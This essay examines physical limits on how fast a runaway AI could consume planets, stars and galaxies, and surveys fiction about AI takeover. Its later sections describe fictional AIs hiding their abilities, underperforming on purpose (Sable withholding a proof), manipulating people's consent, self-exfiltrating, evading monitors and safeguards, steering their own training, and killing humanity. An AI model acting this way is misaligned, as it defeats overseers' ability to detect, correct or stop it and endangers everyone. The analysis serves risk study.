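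Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year using 2017 methods. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, the doubling time is still well under two years. It would be 20 months if people kept half of the output, and closer to two years than one without fossil fuels. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result, since they are a small part of what such an economy produces. Mining is only about one per cent of output, so scarcer ores wouldn't slow growth much either.

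These speeds apply to an economy that is already automated. Growth would be slower during the transition. In Binder's model of that period, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) studied robot production in factories still run by people. They estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. But small numbers are easier to double, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of industrial robot arms, a much older product, was doubling only every eight years.

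Denain and Rivière also considered a sudden jump in demand. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and over two years in most Western countries. Humanoid robots also need precise gearboxes for their joints, and the world's supply would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. They thought that if demand surged hugely at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

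The last column of the table shows how long one tonne of machines would take to grow to the mass of the Earth at each doubling time, if nothing else limited their growth.

| What doubles | Doubling time | From one tonne to the Earth's mass |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's fastest plausible replicator | 100 seconds | 2 hours |
| Drexler's replicator | 1,000 seconds | 20 hours |
| Kurzgesagt's solar collectors | 1 month | 6 years |
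| Output of humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 36 years |
| Binder's automated economy | About 1 year | About 72 years |
| Output of industrial robot arms, 2022–2025 | About 8 years | About 590 years |
| Freitas's space probe of 1980 | 500 years | 36,000 years |

Drexler's replicator doubles about 30,000 times as fast as Binder's economy. A superintelligence would surely find better methods than those of 2017, and Binder expects new technology to make his assumptions obsolete within a few doublings. Nobody knows how much of the gap a superintelligence could close. Denain and Rivière also left out robots that build robots, which would speed up growth once there were enough of them.

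A reader of another essay on the subject, *The industrial explosion*, objected that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels can't double as fast as the essay suggests, because the panels need time to produce the energy for building the copy. A present-day panel takes very roughly a year to produce the energy used to make it. Until panels take less energy to make, a factory that has to build its own can't double much faster than that.

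The supply of sunlight is limited too. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth is almost 9,000 times as much. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all of it after 13 years. Nuclear power could supply more, but generating as much heat as the Sun delivers would make the Earth about 50 °C hotter, so further growth would have to happen in space. At the same pace, the economy would not be using the Sun's entire output until 44 years after the start, and it would need a week of that output to lift the Earth's material into space.

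### Two novels that dismantle planets

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century and beyond, and its schedule is close to these estimates. Near the beginning, the inventor Manfred Macx complains that the solar system is mostly "dumb" matter, which does no computing. He wants to take apart the Moon and Mars and build shells of tiny computers around the Sun, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The programmer Robert Bradbury had named this design a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. Armstrong and Sandberg also based their Mercury calculation on an unpublished analysis by Bradbury.

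By the 2070s in *Accelerando*, the half-built brain dims the sky and plants are dying for lack of light. People are moving to habitats that hang from balloons in Saturn's atmosphere, hoping to leave before the minds in the inner solar system recycle the Earth. Stross allows several decades for the work, and the loss of sunlight becomes a danger long before anything touches the ground. An AI building a Dyson swarm for another purpose would also darken the Earth, even if it never needed the planet's material.

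Stross also accounts for waste heat by making each shell larger and cooler than the one inside it, so the same energy does useful work several times before it escapes. The heat from dismantling a planet gets much less attention. An Earth-sized planet with its surface at 1,700 °C could be dismantled in 30 years only if the launchers' waste heat were less than about a five-hundredth of the energy they delivered.

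Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular* (2007) is sillier, and its machines work faster. An entrepreneur, Jeff Luty, and the President of the United States send self-copying machines called nants to Mars. Within a few years the nants have eaten the planet and become a shell of computers around the Sun. Then they start on the Earth, which Luty wants to replace with a simulation called Vearth. Mars has a tenth of the Earth's mass, so taking it apart would require less energy, but it is also farther from the Sun and gets weaker sunlight. The sunlight that falls on Mars would take about seven million years to supply the energy needed to lift all its material away against its gravity.

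Rucker is more interested in why anybody would want the nants to consume a planet than in whether they could. Macx considers ordinary matter wasted until it computes, but in *Postsingular* a real beach or tree already does something richer than any simulation of it, so Luty's plan would destroy the original to make a poorer copy.

The engineer Ond Lutter stops the nants when they have only begun on the Earth, using a program that makes them run backwards and put everything back. If they had already scattered the whole planet into space, the pieces would have released the 42 megajoules per kilogram again as they fell together, enough to vaporise the rock.

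Ond later releases self-copying machines of his own, the orphids, which settle on every surface without eating it and stop multiplying when there are one or two on each square millimetre. A single orphid needs about 70 doublings to cover the Earth, almost as many as it takes to get from one tonne to the mass of the planet.

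## Could a galaxy or the universe be consumed in days?

Machines that doubled every hour would outweigh the ordinary matter in the observable universe after 167 hours, or about a week, if all of it lay close enough to use. But in a week, light travels only about 1,200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is 40 times as far as Neptune. Light takes about 220 weeks to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Voyager 1, the most distant object people have built, took 49 years to get as far as light travels in a day.

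Greater intelligence wouldn't let an AI travel faster than light. According to relativity, the energy needed to speed up an object rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, and nobody has found a way to send even a message faster. An AI that obeys known physics therefore can't consume a galaxy in days, and a story in which one does has to change the physics.

### From doubling to a growing sphere

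A swarm of self-copying machines can double at a steady rate only while every machine has material nearby. Once those in the middle have used up everything around them, only the ones at the edge can grow. If the edge moves outwards at speed *v* through matter of density *ρ*, the mass converted after time *t* is

*M* = (4/3)π*ρ*(*vt*)³.

The mass now grows with the cube of the time *t*, so it doubles whenever *t* increases by 26 per cent. A front that has been moving for 100 years takes another 26 years to double what it has consumed, and one that has been moving for a million years takes another 260,000.

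A steady doubling outpaces the sphere once the front is older than about 4.3 doubling times (3/ln 2). For machines that double every year, that takes a little more than four years, about as long as the fastest possible probe would take to reach the nearest star.

There are roughly four stars in every thousand cubic light-years around the Sun. An AI spreading in all directions at the speed of light would reach about 17,000 stars in a century and eight times as many in two centuries. Once it had spread beyond the thickness of the Milky Way's fairly thin disc, the number of stars reached would grow only with the square of the time. The far edge of the disc is about 75,000 light-years away, so consuming the galaxy would take at least 75,000 years.

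Real probes would also have to stop to build copies of themselves. If a probe flies five light-years at half the speed of light and then spends 50 years building the next probes, each hop takes 60 years, and the front advances at a twelfth of the speed of light. Faster copying would speed up this advance a lot, but it would make hardly any difference between galaxies, where a flight lasts millions of years.

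Asimov avoided the light-speed limit with hyperspace, and Brown did so with a "sub-ether". *Universal Paperclips* has no map, so it doesn't show the distances involved. Branwen's story stops before the first probe could have arrived anywhere. Roger Williams changed what his fictional universe is made of.

### The computer that edits the universe

Williams explains in *Technical Background* that the invented physics of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* starts from a real component, the tunnel diode. An electron has no single definite position, so one pressed against a very thin insulating barrier sometimes turns up on the other side. In the novel, separate tunnel diodes also influence each other at a distance, and a manufacturer called ChipTec uses this "Correlation Effect" to send signals instantly up to six miles.

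Distant particles can be correlated, which physicists call entanglement, but the correlation can't carry a message. The people at each end see only random results, and they find the correlation when they compare those results through ordinary communication.

ChipTec gives the chips to a programmer named Lawrence, whose earlier computers wasted most of their time waiting for signals to pass between processors. He uses them to build Prime Intellect, which has ten million processors and obeys Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. ChipTec then threatens to scrap it because Lawrence won't remove the laws for military customers. Prime Intellect offers to find a practical use for itself by extending the range of the effect.

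Lawrence shows the AI the secret test data, and in under a minute it has a new theory of physics, which lets it move matter as well as signals. It makes his briefcase vanish from a table and reappear half a metre above. The briefcase then falls because the AI forgets to hold it up. Soon afterwards, the AI teleports a general to another building.

Prime Intellect scans a nearby hospital and finds a 106-year-old woman, Caroline Hubert, dying of a morphine overdose. The First Law forbids it to let her die. It restarts her heart, takes the morphine out of her body molecule by molecule in three minutes, and removes her tumours. But it can't keep her alive and study medicine at the same time, so it turns a crystal of waste silicon into more hardware for itself.

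The new hardware weighs 12 kilograms and uses nearly a megawatt. The narrator says this would melt it in a fraction of a second, although half a minute is closer. Prime Intellect removes the heat using the Correlation Effect, which is not bound by the laws of thermodynamics. Williams thus removes the limits on energy and heat that would slow down any real swarm. Within hours the machine has replaced every radioactive atom on the planet with a harmless one, which disarms the world's nuclear weapons, and has adjusted the buoyancy of submarines to allow for their lighter reactors.

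Williams removed the remaining obstacle, distance, by assuming that the universe is a big computer. He said he needed this assumption to carry the machine's exponential growth as far as possible. Prime Intellect gains the kind of access that someone editing a video game's memory has, and can change both ends of the map at once without waiting for a character to walk across it. It therefore never has to send out a probe.

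In an event called the Change, the AI moves its program onto the hardware that runs the universe and rewrites everything. It stops tracking particles and tracks only the properties that matter to people. The novel puts the universe's capacity at about 10⁸¹ bits, or roughly ten for every atom in the observable universe. Recording one atom's position to within the atom's width would take nearly 370 bits, so it makes sense for the AI to discard most of the detail.

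In Williams's novel, Prime Intellect has consumed the black holes and switched off about four hundred worlds with alien life. Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that left out aliens, and the machine judged that the aliens might one day learn to do the same to people. Lawrence insists that the aliens are not gone, only inactive. Caroline replies that if nobody will ever start them again, they are dead.

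People live on in a simulated paradise where Prime Intellect grants nearly every wish and nobody can die for good. After almost six hundred years, Caroline rows and sails across an artificial ocean for 186 days to confront Lawrence, and discovers that he can only watch. A display shows him the ratio of the harm any action would cause to the harm of not taking it. If the ratio falls below one, Prime Intellect has to act.

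The number for undoing the Change is 4.6. Caroline argues that everyone will eventually ask the machine to stimulate their brain's pleasure centres and never do anything else, so the Change will destroy more people than it saved. The number drops to 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees and asks for the stimulation himself, which lowers it to 0.999. Prime Intellect must now undo the Change, but it lacks the resources and breaks down. Caroline and Lawrence wake up on an Earth without other people.

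Williams didn't offer any of this as a forecast. He wrote in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity* that a very intelligent AI might find powers that people have overlooked, but it can't use powers that don't exist. He thought a real AI's power would probably level off much lower, closer to that of the machines in his short story "Passages in the Void". Those machines are friendly, but their knowledge and control are limited, and their mistake wipes out the human race. Even with the invented physics, his original outline for the novel put a couple of thousand years between the first faster-than-light signals and control of the universe. The novel shortens this to about three years.

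### Too much matter in one place

The television series *Lexx* ignores the speed of light and offers no alternative physics. In its second season (1998–99), a dying scientist named Mantrid moves his mind into a machine and nearly succeeds in turning one of the show's two universes into flying one-armed drones. The heroes notice dark patches in the sky where the drones have been. But if the drones destroyed a star 1,000 light-years away, its light would keep reaching the heroes for another 1,000 years.

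The ending has better physics. The crew's robot discovers much too late that it can make its own self-copying drones. With the robot's help, the crew provokes Mantrid into gathering too many of his drones around their ship. The drones' mass collapses, and the universe collapses with it, while the ship escapes into the other universe.

Any mass *M* becomes a black hole if it fits inside a radius of 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. For the ordinary matter in the Milky Way, that radius is almost six light-days. A machine built from the whole galaxy would therefore have to be more than 11 light-days across to avoid collapsing, and a signal would take more than 11 days to cross it. An AI couldn't turn the galaxy into a single quick-thinking mind, even if all the matter were already gathered in one place.

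### Stories that keep the speed limit

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superintelligence, includes a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the Earth and then spreads into space. In an online note, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. They admit that each technology in it is speculative, but they find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than to predict which inventions would get it there.

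One of these technologies would cool the machinery on Earth by boiling the oceans. Heating and boiling them would absorb about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Using Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram of new machinery, that is enough to absorb the heat from building machines that weigh 7,000 times as much as all life on Earth, but only about six-millionths as much as the planet. Boiling the oceans would save a lot of time at the start, but an AI could do it only once.

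The note also mentions star lifting, pulling hydrogen out of a star and fusing it in a reactor. The Sun burns its hydrogen very slowly and will eventually blow much of it into space unburnt. Lifting all the Sun's material against its gravity would take about 7 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in nearly 60 million years. A machine could get that energy sooner by fusing less than a thousandth of the Sun's hydrogen, but to finish within a week it would need three billion times the Sun's present power. A large stellar explosion can release enough energy in seconds, but it scatters the material instead of delivering it to a factory. Consuming the Sun in days therefore looks hopeless, even though it is only eight light-minutes away.

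Sable is still expanding when it runs into aliens hundreds of millions of years from now. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to convey how much is at stake, and they say it doesn't matter exactly how close a superintelligence gets to the physical limits. That is fair, because their warning is about what happens to people, who would be dead long before the expansion got that far.

Richard Ngo's short story "Succession" gives a much more detailed timetable. Its narrator is a self-copying probe that works for humanity's descendants, not a runaway AI, but a runaway AI could follow the same plan. The probe has travelled for tens of millions of years to another galaxy. After burning nearly all its fuel, it is still moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light, so it brakes again as it swings past the black hole at the galaxy's centre. Fewer than half of such attempts succeed. The black hole's gravity alone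 wouldn't slow the probe, but each kilogram of fuel slows it more when burned at the closest point, where the probe is moving fastest.

A century later, the probe lands on a rocky planet. It takes several years to make its first copy and half a century to make enough copies to start building specialised factories. It also builds a telescope to receive a more intelligent version of its mind, which was too large to carry. Within a few more decades, the machines have hollowed out the planet and moved on to the gas giants and the star. After almost a century of building, they start launching new probes at other galaxies and continue for 100,000 years.

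These probes travel 50 million light-years at a time, at about 99.99 per cent of the speed of light. Over 99 per cent of them are lost, mainly in collisions. At that speed, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of 1.5 tonnes of TNT.

Slowing down one kilogram of probe takes half a billion kilograms of antimatter and an equal amount of ordinary matter to react with it. If the probe weighs 300 kilograms on arrival, getting it and its fuel up to speed takes 1.9 × 10³⁰ joules, about as much as lifting the whole of Mercury into space. The narrator adds that going slower by 0.01 per cent of light speed would halve the energy needed. That is right for a perfect antimatter rocket, which would weigh only about 140 times its payload at launch. For an engine as inefficient as the narrator's, the energy needed would fall at least sixfold, so a slightly slower probe might be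 a better choice than the story suggests.

Ngo also considers how distance affects a single mind. When the probe meets aliens, it has to negotiate a preliminary treaty by itself because an answer from home would take too long. Each part of the agreement becomes final only after a round trip of a billion years. A runaway AI would have the same problem. A question sent to the far side of the Milky Way would not be answered for 150,000 years, so the AI's distant copies would have to act on their own, and only their design would keep them loyal.

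### The price of a launch

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury was only the first half of their paper. The solar collectors would power the launch of self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would use six hours of the Sun's output, which gives the paper its title, *Eternity in six hours*.

They kept the cost down with a payload that could weigh as little as 30 grams and with launchers that stay at home, so each probe carries fuel only for braking. The energy needed to bring a mass *m* up to speed *v* is

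*E* = (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

At 99 per cent of light speed, *γ* is about 7. The 30-gram payload and a perfect antimatter rocket to brake it would together weigh about 420 grams at launch. Accelerating them to that speed would take 2.3 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy humanity uses in a little over three hours.

Six hours of the Sun's output, shared among the four billion or so galaxies that such probes could reach, would provide nearly 9,000 times as much energy for each one. That would allow for spare probes, inefficient launchers and much worse rockets. The energy budget is therefore the strongest part of the estimate. The payload is the weakest, because nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can start an industry from bare rock after millions of years in space.

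### Galaxies that nothing can reach

An AI could reach only a limited number of galaxies because space is expanding. The further away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes, and sufficiently distant ones recede faster than light. Relativity allows this because its speed limit applies to motion through space, not to the expansion of space itself.

Imagine a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. In about 11 billion years, all the real distances will have doubled. Light that leaves the Earth now will cover about 8 billion light-years on the map in that time. During the next doubling it will cover only about half as much, because the same journey on the map has become longer, and then half as much again:

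8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 billion light-years.

A more exact calculation gives a little under 17 billion. Light can never get further than that on the map, however long it travels.

The observable universe extends about 46 billion light-years in every direction, so the reachable universe takes up less than 5 per cent of its volume. The rest is permanently out of reach, though telescopes still pick up light that its galaxies gave off long ago. Losing 95 per cent of all matter removes fewer than five doublings from the machines' growth, but building more machines would not bring that matter within reach.

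Probes don't get as far as light. A coasting probe keeps losing speed relative to the galaxies it passes, since each one is receding faster than the last. If space expanded at a constant rate, a probe launched at speed *v* would cover a fraction (*γ* − 1)/(*γv*/*c*) of light's maximum distance on the map. The table lists this approximation alongside Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts for three launch speeds.

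| Launch speed | Energy per kilogram launched | Share of light's distance | Share of light's volume | Galaxies in reach (Armstrong and Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 27% | 2% | 116 million |
| 80% | 6 × 10¹⁶ J | 50% | 12.5% | 762 million |
| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 87% | 65% | 4.1 billion |

Travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light instead of 50 per cent takes about 40 times the energy per kilogram and brings about 36 times as many galaxies within reach. At either speed, reaching the most distant of them would take many billions of years.

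### Running into somebody else

An expanding AI might also reach galaxies that other civilizations already occupy. Robin Hanson and three co-authors modeled this in a 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. The model starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. If life has to pass through *n* very unlikely steps to reach something like humanity, the chance that it has passed them all by time *t* rises roughly as *t*ⁿ, so most civilizations should appear late. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, but humans appeared when the universe was less than 14 billion years old.

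Hanson and his colleagues suggest that "loud" civilizations set a deadline for others to appear. Loud civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Any new civilization therefore has to arise early, before they fill the universe.

The model fits three quantities: the number of hard steps, how often loud civilizations appear, and how fast they expand. They must expand fast, or we would probably see some of them in the sky. A civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the first light that shows it coming. A probe that travels 50 million light-years at 99.99 per cent of light speed arrives only 5,000 years after the light from its launch, which agrees with the few millennia of warning in "Succession".

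"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quiet" estimates that "loud" civilizations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. It estimates that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that one starting from Earth would meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If those estimates are right, an AI launching probes at 99 per cent of light speed would get less than 1 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached had there been no other civilizations.

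All this rests on a single observation, the date when people appeared. If small, long-lived stars are bad places for life, perhaps because of their violent flares, then humanity isn't especially early and the deadline isn't needed. The model still shows that the paperclip story assumes the first machine to leave its planet will find everything else unclaimed.

### The shortest time for each stage

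The times in the table are the shortest that physics allows, except those for stages inside the solar system, which are guesses based on the limits of heat and energy.

| Stage | Shortest time | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying software across the world's computers | Hours to days | Network connections and people's defences |
| Dismantling a small planet | Decades | Manufacturing time and waste heat |
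| Taking the Sun apart | Probably thousands of years or more | Power and waste heat |
| Arriving at the nearest star | Just over 4 years | Distance |
| Consuming the Milky Way | About 75,000 years | Distance |
| Arriving at Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million years | Distance |
| Getting halfway to the edge of the reachable universe | About 11 billion years | Distance and the expansion of space |

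Only the first stage fits into days, along with killing people, which an AI could do without converting much of the planet.

An AI that wanted the whole reachable universe would also have little reason to rush the early stages. Each year of delay moves the edge of the reachable universe one light-year closer on the map, which shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in five and a half billion. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that about six billion galaxies are within reach at the speed of light, so the loss is roughly one galaxy a year. The AI could wait a century until people trusted it completely and lose only about a hundred galaxies. It would have to hurry only if it expected people to stop it or a rival to move first.

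## Why do the people in these stories fail to stop the machine?

People have their best chance of stopping a runaway AI while it still runs on a computer they own, so a writer has to explain why they don't turn it off then. They may not know how capable it is, or they may respond too slowly to a warning. In one story they like what the machine offers, and in another it outmanoeuvres a company that has taken precautions.

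### An hour on the internet

Tim Urban told the story of Turry on his blog, Wait But Why, in 2015 to explain to general readers why some researchers feared AI. Turry is an AI with a mechanical arm that writes marketing cards by hand. Robotica, a 15-person start-up, has it practise one message, "We love our customers. ~Robotica". Turry photographs each card and compares it with thousands of handwriting samples, and a program rates the result good or bad. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving.

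Turry improves faster than the engineers expect. It invents an algorithm that lets it scan its samples three times as fast, and its conversation gets so good that the engineers enjoy talking to it. When they ask what would help, Turry asks for more examples of casual English to learn slang. The internet is the easiest source, but Robotica, like every AI company in the story, has a rule against connecting an AI that teaches itself. Its competitors are working on handwriting machines too, and the engineers think Turry is far below human intelligence, so they connect it for an hour.

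A month later, everybody in the office starts coughing and dies within five minutes. The same thing happens all over the world, killing more than 99 per cent of people within an hour and the rest by the end of the day. Over the next few months, Turry and a team of microscopic machines turn large parts of the Earth into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of Turry. Stacks of thank-you notes a mile high soon cover what is left. Turry then launches probes to do the same to asteroids and other planets.

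Urban adds that it would then fill the galaxy and eventually the Hubble volume, the region in which galaxies recede from us more slowly than light. That region extends about 14 billion light-years in every direction, roughly as far as a probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed could get.

Turry had become much more intelligent than the engineers realised, and it hid this until they could no longer interfere. The engineers had tested only its handwriting and judged everything else from conversation. Broader tests might have warned them, though Turry could have failed those on purpose.

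The month of preparation is harder to believe. An AI can hide its abilities much more easily than its actions. Turry has to arrange the deaths of more than seven billion people, presumably using other people's computers and equipment, yet nobody investigates any trace of this.

### A warning that needs a second opinion

In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, somebody does follow the traces. By Monday, Clippy has stolen a fortune and taken control of a billion devices, and market and social media data look very strange. Computers at a national laboratory are switched from their usual work to running LevAIthan, a government AI about a hundred times as large as the program that became Clippy.

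LevAIthan consists of many smaller models, each less intelligent than a person. They communicate only in English or other languages people can read. At random moments, the system replaces a model with a person or an older model. The replacement wouldn't understand a private code, so the models can't develop one. This design makes LevAIthan safe but slow. It takes most of Monday to reach a conclusion, and the summary that then arrives on the managers' desks reads "push the big red button now, you monkeys".

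The managers don't have the authority to push buttons, but they can check for a false alarm before they trouble their superiors, so they start a second run and begin to audit gigabytes of messages from the first. Meanwhile, Clippy sends bomb threats, environmental lawsuits and hijacked drones. A fire and a power cut set off LevAIthan's safety devices, which blow up its cables.

It isn't always foolish to check an alarm. Suppose that pushing the button for nothing costs *C*, and that waiting to check a real alarm costs *L*. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, pushing at once costs less on average when

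*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a needless shutdown costs $10 billion and a day's delay in a real emergency costs $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, the managers should shut the machine down even if the alarm has only a 0.01 per cent chance of being real. But an alarm that sensitive might cause a needless shutdown every week, costing about $500 billion a year, and somebody would soon disconnect it. The people who wrote the managers' rules avoided that problem by letting the managers delay a shutdown but not order one.

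The button might not have helped anyway. Branwen remarks that old computer worms never vanish, because some infected machine always survives. On Wednesday people finally take one copy apart and realise what it is. On Thursday they start shutting down parts of the internet. Companies that obey the rules go offline, which causes a global recession, but most individual networks keep running, and cryptocurrency users and gamers try to break through the blockade.

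People had a better chance of stopping the program on the first night, when it copied about 50 terabytes of itself to an outside computer. That was too little data by the company's standards to set off the alarms. The run, which had been getting nearly perfect scores, then ended with a zero. Branwen notes that this would have surprised an auditor, but the company didn't have one.

### The machine that asks permission

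Most people in Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* (2012) come to want what the AI offers, so it doesn't need to hide from them. TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* recounts the plot, in which the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its *My Little Pony* cartoons, and an AI expert named Hanna builds an AI to run it. The AI, Celest-A.I., appears as a pony princess and aims to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It learns to upload people's minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies, but it may do so only with their consent.

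The consent rule is weak. A person only has to say or write the right words, and doesn't have to understand them or be sober. Celest-A.I. is not allowed to coerce anybody, but it is allowed to arrange events so that people decide to come. Many of the first to leave are dying. A girl named Rachel leaves to join the ponies and escape her abusive mother. Celest-A.I. persuades David, a lonely student, by dwelling on his failures with women. Lars goes along with the uploading business because it will make him rich, then finds that money buys less and less as people disappear. After one virtual beer, during which the AI has probably put a large dose of real alcohol into his blood, he agrees to upload too.

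Each departure makes life worse for those who stay, since the people who do essential but unpleasant jobs leave too. If half of the remaining people left every year, seven billion would shrink to one in about 33 years, which fits the few decades that humanity lasts in the story. The last man on Earth never agrees to leave. Celest-A.I. waits for him to die, then turns the planet into computronium, then the Milky Way, then one galaxy after another. Its probes travel slower than light, but it is immortal and can wait. It lost only a few dozen galaxies by spending decades persuading people.

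Celest-A.I. needs consent only from beings that meet its programmed definition of a human. In a distant galaxy it finds six-limbed creatures whose brains meet that definition, so it persuades them to upload, but it takes other intelligent species apart for material. Roger Williams's Prime Intellect switched off the aliens it found because of a similar gap in its maker's definition, and Iceman knew Williams's novel. Hanna briefly dreams that her AI will discover a law of physics and become omnipotent at once, then scolds herself for magical thinking.

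Readers could dispute whether the people in Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* fail at all. The characters live on as ponies for hundreds of millions of years, mostly without getting bored, partly because Celest-A.I. can remove the feeling. In *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fan fiction, Branwen reports that about half of readers see a utopia and half a horrifying dystopia. Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, but in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) he rejected the idea that ordinary training would give an AI hidden goals.

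If the rule had required people to be sober and well informed, Lars's drunken consent would not have counted. But Celest-A.I. could still have waited until life outside was so bad that a sober, well-informed person would say yes.

### Sable's slow takeover

In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the people who face an AI called Sable have tried to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that the story is only one example of how a disaster might happen. It begins when a company called Galvanic runs Sable on a set of math problems, using 200,000 processors for 16 hours.

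AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book with a video version and quotes figures for how much Sable thinks. Sable thinks in long lists of numbers rather than words, and each processor produces a hundred lists a second, for more than a trillion in total. If each list is worth one word, a person would need over 14,000 years to think as much, though a single processor does only about a month's worth of human thinking. The 14,000-year figure is meaningful only because Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable a new technique that lets all the processors share memories and work as one mind. The video's makers replaced this with many separate copies of Sable to show that the plot doesn't need a major breakthrough.

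Galvanic has about half a dozen safeguards to keep Sable from escaping, all tested on earlier models. If six safeguards each caught nine attempts in ten and failed independently, only one attempt in a million would get past them all, but one change can defeat several at once. During the run, Sable works out so many new ways of thinking that its private language changes, and a safeguard that should have raised the alarm doesn't. Any others that relied on reading its thoughts could fail for the same reason.

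Sable solves a few of the problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, unproved because a proof would attract attention. Sable knows that Galvanic will use its answers to train it further, so it repeats certain thoughts while it works, hoping the training will strengthen them in later versions. After it escapes, its copies break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model that the company is making. Sable builds specialised versions of itself that follow orders, including one for biomedicine, and a pandemic spreads around the world in several waves.

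In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped to the ending. Yudkowsky and Soares thought readers would find a faster story less plausible, even though real technology sometimes advances suddenly. But the slow version creates another problem, because it gives people many more chances to notice something.

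*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that Sable needed a challenge, or readers might think it had won only because the book was cynical about companies. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the company's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story", since a sufficiently paranoid company would have seen the warning signs and shut Sable down immediately. But it predicts that real companies will make more and stupider blunders than Galvanic does.

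These answers are compatible, because a company can install many alarms and still keep going when one rings. But the story depends on Galvanic's decision to keep going. Sable's intelligence explains how it gets past the safeguards, but not why Galvanic ignores the warning signs it does see.

### What the four plots assume

| AI | One dominant AI? | Early warning? | Another AI on people's side? | When would a shutdown have worked? |
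|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turry | Yes | No | No | Before the hour online |
| Clippy | Yes, after it destroys LevAIthan | Yes, including an earlier accident | LevAIthan, for a day | Before it copied itself on the first night |
| Celest-A.I. | Yes, it eliminates its rivals | Yes, from Hanna's previous AI | Only Celest-A.I., which protects people from worse machines | Probably early on, but few people want one |
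| Sable | Yes | Yes, signs of scheming | No | Before it escaped |

Three of the four stories contain an early failure, but people learn too little from it. In Branwen's, an accident with a system called FluttershAI led to an international agreement on large training runs. FluttershAI had needed at least 75,000 petaflop-days of computing (a petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer that does a million billion operations a second), so the agreement covers runs above 50,000. But if the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, within five months it would be possible to train an equally capable system without exceeding that limit.

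Hanna's previous AI, Loki, showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and her team successfully shut it down. But she feared that somebody else would soon build a dangerous AI, so she hurried to finish a better one, with safeguards that were only mostly right.

The lone AI is partly a convenience. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a plot with several would be harder to write and full of factional politics. They also think a real AI may cross an important threshold before the others, as humans crossed one that chimpanzees never did. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones but grows about 400-million-fold in a thousand generations if each produces 1.02.

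The self-improvement loop described earlier doesn't have such a sharp threshold. In that model, if the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days, ten doublings take about 320 days when *r* is 0.98 and 282 when it is 1.02. A company just below the threshold would hardly fall behind one just above it in the first year. An AI might still cross a different kind of threshold by gaining a new ability that the model doesn't include.

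The size of a lead also depends on the pace of progress. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, a company three months ahead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same company's software is eight times as efficient. The other companies would then need to respond much faster or find some way to make the leader wait.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that several AIs wouldn't change the ending, because they could cooperate with one another in ways that harm humanity. This holds only if none of the AIs cares about people, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Companies could also use weaker AIs to watch stronger ones, but keeping an AI trustworthy can mean slowing it down. LevAIthan's makers slowed it down for this reason, while Clippy had no such handicap.

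*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that stronger computer security and stricter controls on laboratories would help a little against an AI that has already escaped, but that a superintelligence would find another route, probably one that nobody can foresee. The paper concludes that people can realistically stop a superintelligence only before anyone builds it.

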